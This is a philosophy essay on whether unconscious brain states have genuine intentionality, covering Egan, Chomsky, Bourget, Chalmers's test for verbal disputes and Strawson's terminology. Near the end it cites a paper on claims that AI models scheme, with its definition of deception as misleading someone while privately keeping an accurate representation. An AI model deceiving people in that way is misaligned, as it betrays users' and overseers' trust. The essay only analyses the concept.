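Egan thinks the scientific theory of reaching ascribes only mathematical contents to the brain's states. The inputs to the second step represent two vectors, and the output represents their difference. This description applies wherever the mechanism is. A sailor who knows the way from home port to both the ship and a buried treasure could use the same subtraction to set a course for the treasure. A mechanism in a brain kept alive in a vat could also perform the subtraction.

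When a scientist adds that the output represents how far the hand is from the block, Egan calls this a gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to explain. The gloss also introduces the idea of a mistake. With the prism glasses on, the brain still subtracts one vector from another correctly. We say it misrepresents the block's position only because we have in mind the task of grasping the block. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this view as an alternative to both realism about content and fictionalism, which treats content as a useful fiction.

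A mathematical description alone does not explain why the hand reaches the block. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan says the theory also has an ecological component, made up of general facts about the organism's normal surroundings, including reliable correlations between inner states and distant things. She thinks these facts and the computation together explain successful reaching, without any need to call the states representations.

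Egan and Shea agree about most of what explains a reaching movement. But Shea counts a system's surroundings among its properties, and thinks they help determine what its states represent. Egan thinks the same correlations are compatible with several contents, and that scientists choose among these contents for convenience. For example, a scientist explaining a frog's place in its environment might say that its visual state represents a fly, while one explaining how the frog catches prey might say that the same state represents a small dark moving thing.

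A reader of Egan's summary objected that scientists can't pick out the relevant correlations without first interpreting the states. Egan replied that scientists begin with an ability described in intentional terms, such as knowing where an object is, but that their explanation of it need not be intentional. This is a good but incomplete reply, because she also concedes that what counts as relevant depends partly on the scientist's purposes, which makes the line between theory and gloss less sharp. Mace and Roskies suggest in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan's realism about vehicles fits uneasily with her pragmatic view of their contents. One reason for concern is that neuroscientists often identify a group of cells as a vehicle by finding that its activity varies with something outside the brain.

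Mathematical content is also less definite than it looks. Suppose we reinterpret every state in the reaching system as standing for the mirror image of its original vector. The system still subtracts, because for any linear transformation $A$,

$$At - Ah = A(t-h).$$

The fact that the brain performs a subtraction doesn't settle which vectors it subtracts, much as functional role failed to settle the contents of thoughts in the swapping argument. Egan sees little point in asking whether the brain's states really represent particular vectors, because the mathematics describes how those states are causally organised.

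This suits the separation view. Egan even says that positing states with full intentionality would be a failure in a computational theory, since intentionality is one of the things cognitive scientists hope to explain. She also rejects Horgan and Graham's proposal that conscious states fix the contents of unconscious ones, because researchers don't assign contents that way. C. R. Gallistel, for example, studied where the Tunisian desert ant goes and how it errs, and concluded that it keeps a record of its position, regardless of whether ants have experiences.

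But a defender of the separation view can accept Egan's position only for subpersonal states. In her 2025 book, Egan claims that people ascribe content for practical purposes to conscious thoughts about Paris or Napoleon as well as to states in the motor cortex. The separation view needs the content of conscious thoughts to be more than a gloss of this kind. Its defenders would have to say that introspection reveals real content in conscious thoughts and that nothing comparable reveals it in subpersonal states. They also have to count mathematical content as a kind of functional role, since no brain state can track a number by being caused by it.

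### Chomsky on representation without objects

Chomsky denies that "representation" in theories of vision and language means representation *of* anything. In a 1995 article that Egan quotes, he discusses experiments in which people see a rotating cube, and says there is no meaningful question about the content of their internal representations. He writes that no notion like "content" or "representation of" "figures within the theory". "Cube representation" names a type of state, which might result from a real cube, brief flashes on a screen or some other stimulation of the retina.

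In reaching, this means that a certain type of state in one area causes a certain type of state in the next. That would explain why the shoulder turns by 30° and the elbow straightens by the same amount, but not why the hand ends up at the block, unless we added the facts about correlation that Egan puts in her ecological component.

Chomsky's proposal is more attractive in linguistics, where there may be nothing comparable to the block. The sound of "Visiting relatives can be boring" does not contain noun phrases that a detector could respond to. Georges Rey thinks that noun phrases don't exist but that people represent them anyway, as they can represent unicorns. His book *Representation of language* defends much of Chomsky's linguistics but rejects Chomsky's attempt to do without intentionality. A simpler interpretation is that linguists who talk about representations usually just mean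 structures in the mind. If so, a linguist who says that a hearer represents "visiting relatives" in one of two ways is saying which structure the hearer's states have. Even misunderstanding need not involve a state that is about a noun phrase, because it may be enough that the speaker's states have one structure and the hearer's have the other.

Egan objects that Chomsky's notion would count too many of the intermediate states in intelligent systems as representations. She also thinks that linguists need representational content to show that their theories explain an ability, such as understanding speech. Chomsky would reply that words like "misperception" and "error" reflect our own interests and have no place in science. But when someone wearing prism glasses reaches for an object and misses, a scientist who refuses to call this an error still has to explain the miss.

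Defenders of the separation view could adopt Chomsky's notion everywhere, but they would have no way to say that an unconscious state is inaccurate. They would also find it much harder to explain, as Ramsey demands, what makes a state a representation and not just a cause. They do not have to accept Chomsky's wider doubts. In *The Science of Language* (2012), a book of interviews with James McGilvray, Chomsky says there is no reason to believe in a relation between words and things. That doubt would apply to what people consciously say as well as to how they process it.

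According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mendelovici does not think that conscious intentionality is a relation to separately existing things either. So she has to argue that grammatical states lack intentionality because they have no phenomenal consciousness, not because they are unrelated to anything.

The separation view allows unconscious states to represent in different ways. Its most sensible version would probably use Shea's account for reaching and something like Chomsky's for grammar. The choice between Shea and Egan matters less, because both accounts let a scientist make the same predictions about the prism glasses.

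### Does intentionality explain any behaviour?

An opponent can object that, on this view, genuine intentionality explains no behaviour. If tracking and functional role explain how D.F. reaches the block, they should also explain how another person consciously sees a block and decides to pick it up, since conscious states also track things and have functional roles.

This doesn't follow from D.F.'s case alone. A calculator adds 17 and 25 without thinking, but that doesn't show that a person's thoughts make no difference to their answer. The objection is harder to resist if conscious action also has a complete chain of physical causes from retina to arm. How phenomenal intentionality theorists should respond depends on how they think consciousness is related to the brain. If a conscious thought is a brain state, it causes whatever that brain state causes. If it is something more than a brain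 state, as the argument from determinacy implies, they have to explain how it can affect the body. They have the same problem with pain, so it isn't specific to intentionality.

Even if conscious thoughts have effects, what they are about might make no difference. Shea uses an example from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit to discuss a similar worry about scientific content. A square peg won't go into a round hole of the same area, and its squareness explains this even if the particular bits of wood that collide do all the pushing. Shea argues that content can explain behaviour at least in this sense, and leaves open whether it is also a cause.

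Explanations of successful behaviour do not as clearly need aboutness. When someone consciously sees that a block is 5 centimetres wide and grasps it, we can explain their success by the accuracy of the experience. But a tracking state would be accurate under the same condition, so the explanation doesn't need aboutness. Colour is a harder case for aboutness. Even if experiences of red are always mistaken, as Mendelovici thinks, people still use them to pick ripe tomatoes. They succeed because the experience reliably occurs when the tomato reflects light in a certain way, which is also tracking. If intentionality influences behaviour, it presumably does so by affecting how one thought leads to another.

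### Responding to content and emulating it

Bourget (2017) argues in *The Rational Role of Experience* that it does. He quotes a passage in which Sherlock Holmes notices that a bell-rope is a dummy and that the bed beneath it is clamped to the floor. Holmes suspects that the rope is a bridge for something coming to the bed, and then thinks of a snake. Each thought seems to lead to the next because of what it represents about the world.

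Bourget's argument that only conscious content can do this goes roughly as follows:

1. Reasoning responds to the contents of thoughts.
2. Reasoning takes place in the brain, so it can respond only to contents that depend on what is in the brain.
3. Tracking depends partly on the surroundings, and functional roles within the brain do not determine contents.
4. The content of a conscious experience depends on what is in the brain, and consciousness can account for it.
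5. So the best explanation is that reasoning responds to conscious contents.

As Mendelovici and Bourget summarise his position, states without phenomenal intentionality allow only an emulation of thinking that responds to content.

Many philosophers would reject the first step. They think a brain responds only to the physical properties of its representational vehicles, and that evolution and learning have arranged these properties so that the transitions between vehicles usually make sense. Shea explains reaching this way. Bourget needs some evidence that conscious thinking is different.

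His best example involves large numbers. The volume of the Sun is about $1.412 \times 10^{18}$ cubic kilometres. We can easily see what a tenth of that would be, but not an eighth. If we write the same volume in base 8, where "10" means eight, an eighth becomes easy to see instead.

| | Volume of the Sun | A tenth of it | An eighth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | $1.412 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.412 \times 10^{17}$ | $1.765 \times 10^{17}$ |
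| Base 8 | $1.163 \times 10^{24}$ | $7.65 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.163 \times 10^{23}$ |

Bourget argues that if people were thinking about the volume itself, the choice of base should make no difference. Since it does, he concludes that they must be manipulating numerals. By contrast, someone who understands that there is a square can infer that something has four sides, whatever words they use. Bourget says that they can grasp this content because it can enter consciousness. He gives a similar explanation of why people who would help a starving child brought to their home may do nothing when they read that poverty kills millions. They can be conscious of one child's suffering but not of millions of people's, so when they read the statistics, only words and numerals come to mind.

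This reply gives intentionality a role in explaining thought, but intentionality directly explains only a small part of what people call thinking. Bourget thinks people precisely grasp only very small whole numbers, perhaps up to 5. In his view, someone who works out that 45 − 30 is 15 is therefore mostly following rules for numerals, though consciously. He thinks people also reason about democracy largely with words. He compares consciousness to a computer's central processor, which responds only to simple instructions but can run programs in richer languages by translating them.

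The example of the Sun shows that people often rely on symbols, but not that they do anything fundamentally different when they think about squares. A functional role theorist can say that seeing or imagining a square lets a person quickly draw many conclusions about its sides and corners, while a long numeral allows few. A system also may not grasp a content even when the format makes no difference to its performance. A program that converted all numerals into one internal code could divide by eight equally fast in either base, and Bourget would not say that it grasped the volume of the Sun. A child in one's home arouses pity and is easy to help, which could also explain the contrast between the child and the statistics.

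A better test would keep the format the same and vary whether people were conscious of the representation. Bourget mentions pictures that compare the Sun to a basketball and the Earth to an apple seed. A person who sees one can work out that the Sun's diameter is at least 20 times the Earth's by imagining a row of seeds in front of the ball. Experimenters could let one group see such a picture consciously and mask it for another. If the masked group could draw the same range of new conclusions, Bourget would have to say either that they had an experience they couldn't report or that they had emulated the reasoning perfectly. If the masked group couldn't draw those conclusions, the result would support his claim that flexible reasoning depends on consciousness.

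D.F. already provides a little evidence of this kind, since the information that guides her grip doesn't help her show a block's width. Bourget would expect this, but Stich would also expect it of a state that is isolated from a person's beliefs. Many scientists think conscious information is distributed widely through the brain, where it is available for reasoning and decisions. Bourget cites their work in support of his theory, and suggests that the brain distributes conscious information because only conscious states make contents available to reason with. But the wide distribution might be enough to explain the flexible reasoning, without appeal to aboutness.

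No behavioural experiment could settle this last point. To isolate what aboutness contributes, an experimenter would have to remove it from a state without changing the state's functional role. But that role includes the state's effects, so the person would behave the same way.

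## Whether the disagreement is only about words

A tracking theorist and someone who holds the separation view can agree about everything that happens when D.F. picks up a block. They agree that a state in her dorsal stream tracks the block's width, that this state helps set how far her fingers open, and that she is not conscious of it. They also agree that another person who looks at the block consciously experiences its width, and that this experience tracks the width too. They seem to disagree only about whether to call the dorsal state intentional. If so, they are arguing about a word, and the argument would end if either of them gave it up.

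Defenders of the separation view sometimes come close to saying that the disagreement is only about words. Mendelovici and Bourget describe their definition of intentionality by example as a terminological choice. They make the same point about wide contents, which depend partly on a person's surroundings. For example, a thought that water is wet may represent H₂O even if the thinker knows no chemistry. They think people represent such contents only in a loose sense, but admit that whether a content counts as intentional "turns largely on how we define" the term.

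The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the disagreement about standing beliefs might also be partly about words. Searle thinks these beliefs have intentionality and Mendelovici thinks they don't, but both treat them as dispositions to have conscious thoughts.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers describes a way to find out whether a dispute is only about words. His first example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping it between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who agree about where the man and the squirrel were can disagree only about the phrase "go round".

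Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another, so we have to test whether it is verbal for particular pairs of opponents.

To apply his test, we ban the disputed expression and its synonyms. Then we look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original dispute. If we find one, the dispute was not only about words. If we don't, it probably was. Roughly, a disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it, either way, would settle the original dispute too.

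When people argue about what something is, Chalmers recommends replacing its name with two new terms. Suppose one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. We can call these abilities freedom₁ and freedom₂. If the philosophers disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂, their disagreement is about more than words. If they agree about what each ability is worth and what depends on it, they were probably arguing only about how to use the word "freedom".

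Chalmers offers this as a rule of thumb, and philosophers still disagree about how to define a verbal dispute. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, finds problems with earlier accounts and proposes another. Miller (2023), in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Common Ground*, builds on that work using common ground, roughly what people in a conversation take for granted.

### Intentionality under two new names

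Suppose we stop using the words "intentionality", "aboutness", "content" and "represents". Let N be the feature that people notice in their own conscious thoughts and visual experiences, whatever its nature turns out to be. Let T be the tracking and functional role that scientists attribute to a state when they call it a representation. The examples used to define N are all conscious, but the definition leaves open whether unconscious states can have N too, since otherwise they would lack it by definition.

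Now consider three sentences:

1. The state that guides D.F.'s hand has T.
2. A conscious experience of the block's width has N.
3. The state that guides D.F.'s hand has N.

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts sentences 1 and 2. Mendelovici rejects sentence 3, but a tracking theorist accepts it, because on that theory N consists in tracking and the dorsal state tracks the width in the right way. They disagree without using any of the banned words, so their dispute is not wholly verbal. Mendelovici's disputes with some other philosophers are different. The table gives the answers their views suggest.

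| Philosopher | Does the state guiding D.F.'s hand have N? | Dispute with Mendelovici |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking theorist | yes, because N is a kind of T | substantive |
| Piccinini | apparently yes, since he thinks conscious states differ only in being conscious | substantive |
| Davies | perhaps not, but cognitive science uses other kinds of aboutness | mostly verbal |
| Shea | leaves this open | mostly verbal |
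| Kriegel | not in itself, but an ideal interpreter would ascribe a content to it | largely verbal |

In *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, Piccinini objects that much intentionality is obviously unconscious. If he means T, everyone agrees with him, so the claim is no objection to Mendelovici. If he means N, the claim isn't obvious.

Chalmers thinks Ruth Millikan could avoid this kind of dispute. She presents her theory as an account of what meaning really is, not an analysis of the concept. He suggests she would do better to say that she doesn't care what meaning is, and that content based on biological function explains much of what meaning was supposed to explain. It would then not matter whether a swamp duplicate's words meant anything. On this interpretation, her theory is about T, and Mendelovici need not reject it.

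Once people agree about the properties of N and T, any remaining disagreement about which is *really* intentionality can only be about how a community uses the word, if Chalmers's reply to similar objections is right. Surveys like Favela and Machery's can help to settle that disagreement. But even if every neuroscientist had been happy to say that a brain area's activity is "about" a face, we would have learned what they mean by "about", not whether the activity has N.

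### What they still disagree about

Even with the ban in place, people can still disagree about whether N reduces to T. According to Kriegel, the main research programme on intentionality since the late 1970s has been the search for a natural relation that holds between a brain state and the world exactly when the state represents the world. If such a relation explains N, two states that are alike in T can't differ in N, and a robot that was never conscious could have N. Tracking theorists should also expect better versions of their theories to remove apparent mismatches, such as the one between the colours people seem to see and the properties their visual systems track. Someone who holds the separation view expects some to remain whatever property the theorists choose.

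But D.F.'s dorsal state might lack N even if N reduces to T. Bourget and Mendelovici point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that phenomenal intentionality theory is strictly compatible with tracking and functional role theories, because consciousness might turn out to be a kind of tracking or functional role. For example, a state might be conscious exactly when its information is available to many of the mind's subsystems, and N might consist in this availability. Mendelovici would then be wrong that N is something other than tracking and functional role, but right that the dorsal state lacks it.

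Chalmers allows an exception to his test, because some concepts may be so basic that we can no longer state the disagreement once we ban the words for them. He calls these bedrock concepts, and consciousness is one of his main candidates. Two people might agree about everything mice do and still really disagree about whether mice are conscious. Daniel Dennett, by contrast, thinks no real question remains once we have settled the functional facts. Chalmers adds that some philosophers may also regard the concept of an intentional state as bedrock.

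If we say that only a choice of word remains once we know what the dorsal state tracks and does, we assume, against Mendelovici, that there is no further fact about whether the state has N. Anyone could protect a pointless dispute by declaring its main concept bedrock, and Chalmers warns that such a claim is seldom plausible. Mendelovici needs to make it only about consciousness, because she identifies N with a form of consciousness.

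The two sides may also disagree about whether conscious and unconscious representations form one natural kind, a group whose members are similar enough that what we learn about some is a good guide to the rest. If Ned Block is right that conscious and unconscious visual representations form one kind, discoveries about how unconscious vision adjusts for changes in lighting should carry over to conscious vision. But defenders of the separation view can expect this too, since conscious experiences have T as well as N. They would expect discoveries to stop carrying over where N makes a difference, perhaps in reasoning.

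This disagreement could also become one about words. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while admitting that it has lungs and warm blood. Whales resemble typical fish superficially and other mammals biologically, and each grouping is useful for some purposes. Likewise, conscious and unconscious representations might form one kind for explaining movement and two kinds for explaining thought, and scientists could use both groupings without disagreeing.

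Another question is whether N is necessary for having reasons. The encyclopedia quotes Pautz's claim that consciousness grounds rationality because it plays a part in basic norms about what to believe. Suppose D.F.'s dorsal state starts to give her hunches about the widths of blocks. The hunches are nearly always right, but she has no experience of width and has never checked them. Someone who thinks only states with N can supply reasons will say the dorsal state gives her no reason to believe the hunches. Someone who thinks T is enough may say it does, because the process is reliable.

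They could simply be using "reason" in different ways. Chalmers describes a similar dispute about justified belief, in which one philosopher requires evidence available to the believer and another requires a method that tends to produce true beliefs. Both could agree that D.F.'s hunches meet only the requirement about method. They would still have a real disagreement if one thought she should trust her hunches and the other thought she should not.

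Self-knowledge raises a similar question. People can usually tell what they are thinking without working it out. The encyclopedia summarises a 2004 argument by Pitt that the best explanation is that each thought has its own felt character, which is also its content. This suggests that nobody could know what an unconscious state represents in the same direct way. Joseph Levine replies that a person may simply form an accurate representation of what they are thinking, without inference. If that is enough for direct knowledge, a mechanism that monitored D.F.'s dorsal stream could in principle give her direct knowledge of what that stream registers.

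It is harder to tell whether a disagreement about understanding is only about words, because people use "understanding" so differently. Galen Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. He argues that they can hear the same sounds and still have different experiences, because one of them understands the news. A machine with no experiences might translate the broadcast and answer questions about it. A philosopher who thinks that understanding requires experience will say that the machine doesn't understand the news, while a functional role theorist can say that it does.

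*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that debates about whether AI systems understand often result more from different criteria for understanding than from disagreement about the evidence, but that clarifying the concept can't settle them by itself. If we ban the word "understand", we can ask separately what the machine can do with the broadcast and whether it experiences what the words mean. The two philosophers might agree on both answers. They would disagree about more than the word if one accepted Bourget's view that only conscious states allow thinking to respond to content, since this might limit how flexibly the machine could reason.

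### Strawson's choice of words

In *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, a draft from about 2002, Strawson accepts that much of the debate is about wording, and defends his own. He uses "intentionality" only for being aware of something, which requires experience. He uses "aboutness" much more widely, so that a photograph or a reflection in a pool can be about a mountain, and he doesn't mind if someone says a thermostat has aboutness too.

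He imagines five robots that pick up the blue cubes in a room and drop them in a box. None of them has experience, so he denies that they have intentionality. He is happy to let others decide which of them have aboutness. The last two columns give two of the answers he mentions, though the reasons in the headings are only one way to make sense of those answers.

| Robot | How it came to sort cubes | Aboutness, if it must come from a designer | Aboutness, if it can come from design or learning |
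|---|---|---|---|
| R1, "Luke" | people built and programmed it to do so | yes | yes |
| R2 | people built it, but a freak burst of radiation programmed it | no | no |
| R3 | people programmed it to learn the task | yes | yes |
| R4, "Fluke" | an exact copy of Luke that appeared by accident | no | no |
| R5 | an exact copy of R3 that appeared by accident, and so also learns | no | yes |

To explain what experience adds, Strawson describes two people whose experiences are exactly alike, each as if thinking about a certain statue. One person's experience goes back to seeing a real statue on Easter Island, or pictures of it, and the other's results from a freak event in the brain. He says only the experience with the right history is about the statue. The two experiences differ only in their causes, like a portrait of someone and an identical picture that an artist made up. Luke has the right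 causal contact with a blue cube, so he lacks only the experience that a person looking at the cube has. Strawson concludes that intentionality is no more puzzling than experience.

On Strawson's usage, nobody can be in an intentional state about Pegasus, because Pegasus doesn't exist. Mendelovici and Bourget allow such states, but they need not disagree with him about what happens when someone thinks of Pegasus, so this difference seems to be verbal.

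Strawson's disagreement with Jerry Fodor is more substantive. Strawson argues that if unconscious states in people had genuine mental content, the states of robots and pocket calculators could have it too. He thinks they can't, so he concludes that unconscious states in people don't have it either. Fodor accepts the conditional but draws the opposite conclusion. In an email that Strawson quotes, Fodor says that a robot's thinking that it's raining need be no different from his own thinking so. If they disagree about whether the robot has N, their dispute is not just about words.

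Strawson expects critics to say that he is only expressing a terminological preference. He accepts this, but says the preference marks a real and important difference in nature. Beings that have experiences do differ from beings that don't, but Fodor could agree and mark that difference with the word "experience". If Strawson needs the word "intentionality" as well, it should mark something more specific.

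One of Strawson's examples suggests that it does. An imaginary creature called K looks after horses very competently. It also has colour experiences, but they have no outside causes and play no part in what it does. K behaves as if it had thoughts about horses, but Strawson denies that it has genuine intentionality. On his view, then, intentionality requires the right kind of experience. He admits that he can't say exactly what kind is enough, but thinks that everyone knows it from their own case. This is very close to the way Mendelovici and Bourget use examples to pick out N.

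Strawson also claims that nothing is accurate or inaccurate until there is experience. This is harder to defend. If a smear on Luke's camera makes its software classify a red cube as blue, Luke will put the wrong cube in the box. Everyone can agree about what happened and why. Refusing to call Luke's state inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation and makes this sort of failure harder to describe.

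### Words that carry norms

A dispute about a word can matter if people attach norms to the word. Chalmers points out that calling an act "torture" may greatly affect people's attitudes to it, even if they already agree about what happened. He treats the question of what a word ought to mean, which Charles Peirce called "the ethics of terminology", as substantive. For example, astronomers who argue about whether Pluto is a planet are arguing about how they should use "planet".

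"Intentionality" may have effects like this because many philosophers associate it with having a mind. The norms are clearer for words whose definitions mention representation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on claims that AI models scheme, says that an agent deceives someone only if it misleads them while privately keeping an accurate representation of the truth. If T is enough for such a representation, researchers could look for it with experiments like Harding's, but if N is necessary, they would also need evidence of N, even though the word "deception" sounds equally serious in both cases.

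*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) examines technical terms in AI that keep the associations of ordinary mental words. It notes, for example, that a well-known paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps included a caveat about the word "reasoning", but not in the title.

One can reply that people should argue for the norms directly. If a model gives a false answer that harms someone, we can ask whether the model carried the correct information, whether it used that information in producing the answer, and who should be responsible for the harm, all without deciding whether its states are intentional. Someone who thinks blame requires consciousness needs an argument for that, and can't get one from a definition of "intentionality". Chalmers makes a similar point about free will. Even if the ordinary word "freedom" refers to freedom₁, we still have to find out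 whether freedom₁ is valuable.

This reply seems right, but the choice of words still matters, since most readers of a headline won't see the argument behind it. New terms can help, such as Mendelovici's "TR-representation" and those Chalmers has proposed for AI. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces "generalized propositional attitudes", which let researchers discuss a system's models and goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* similarly describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines quasi-belief just as some philosophers define belief, but offers the definition as a stipulation, not as a theory of what belief is.

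The term "quasi-belief" may suggest that a system has no real beliefs, and "representation" may suggest that a brain state has more than T. Writers can prevent both misunderstandings by saying whether they are attributing N, T or both.
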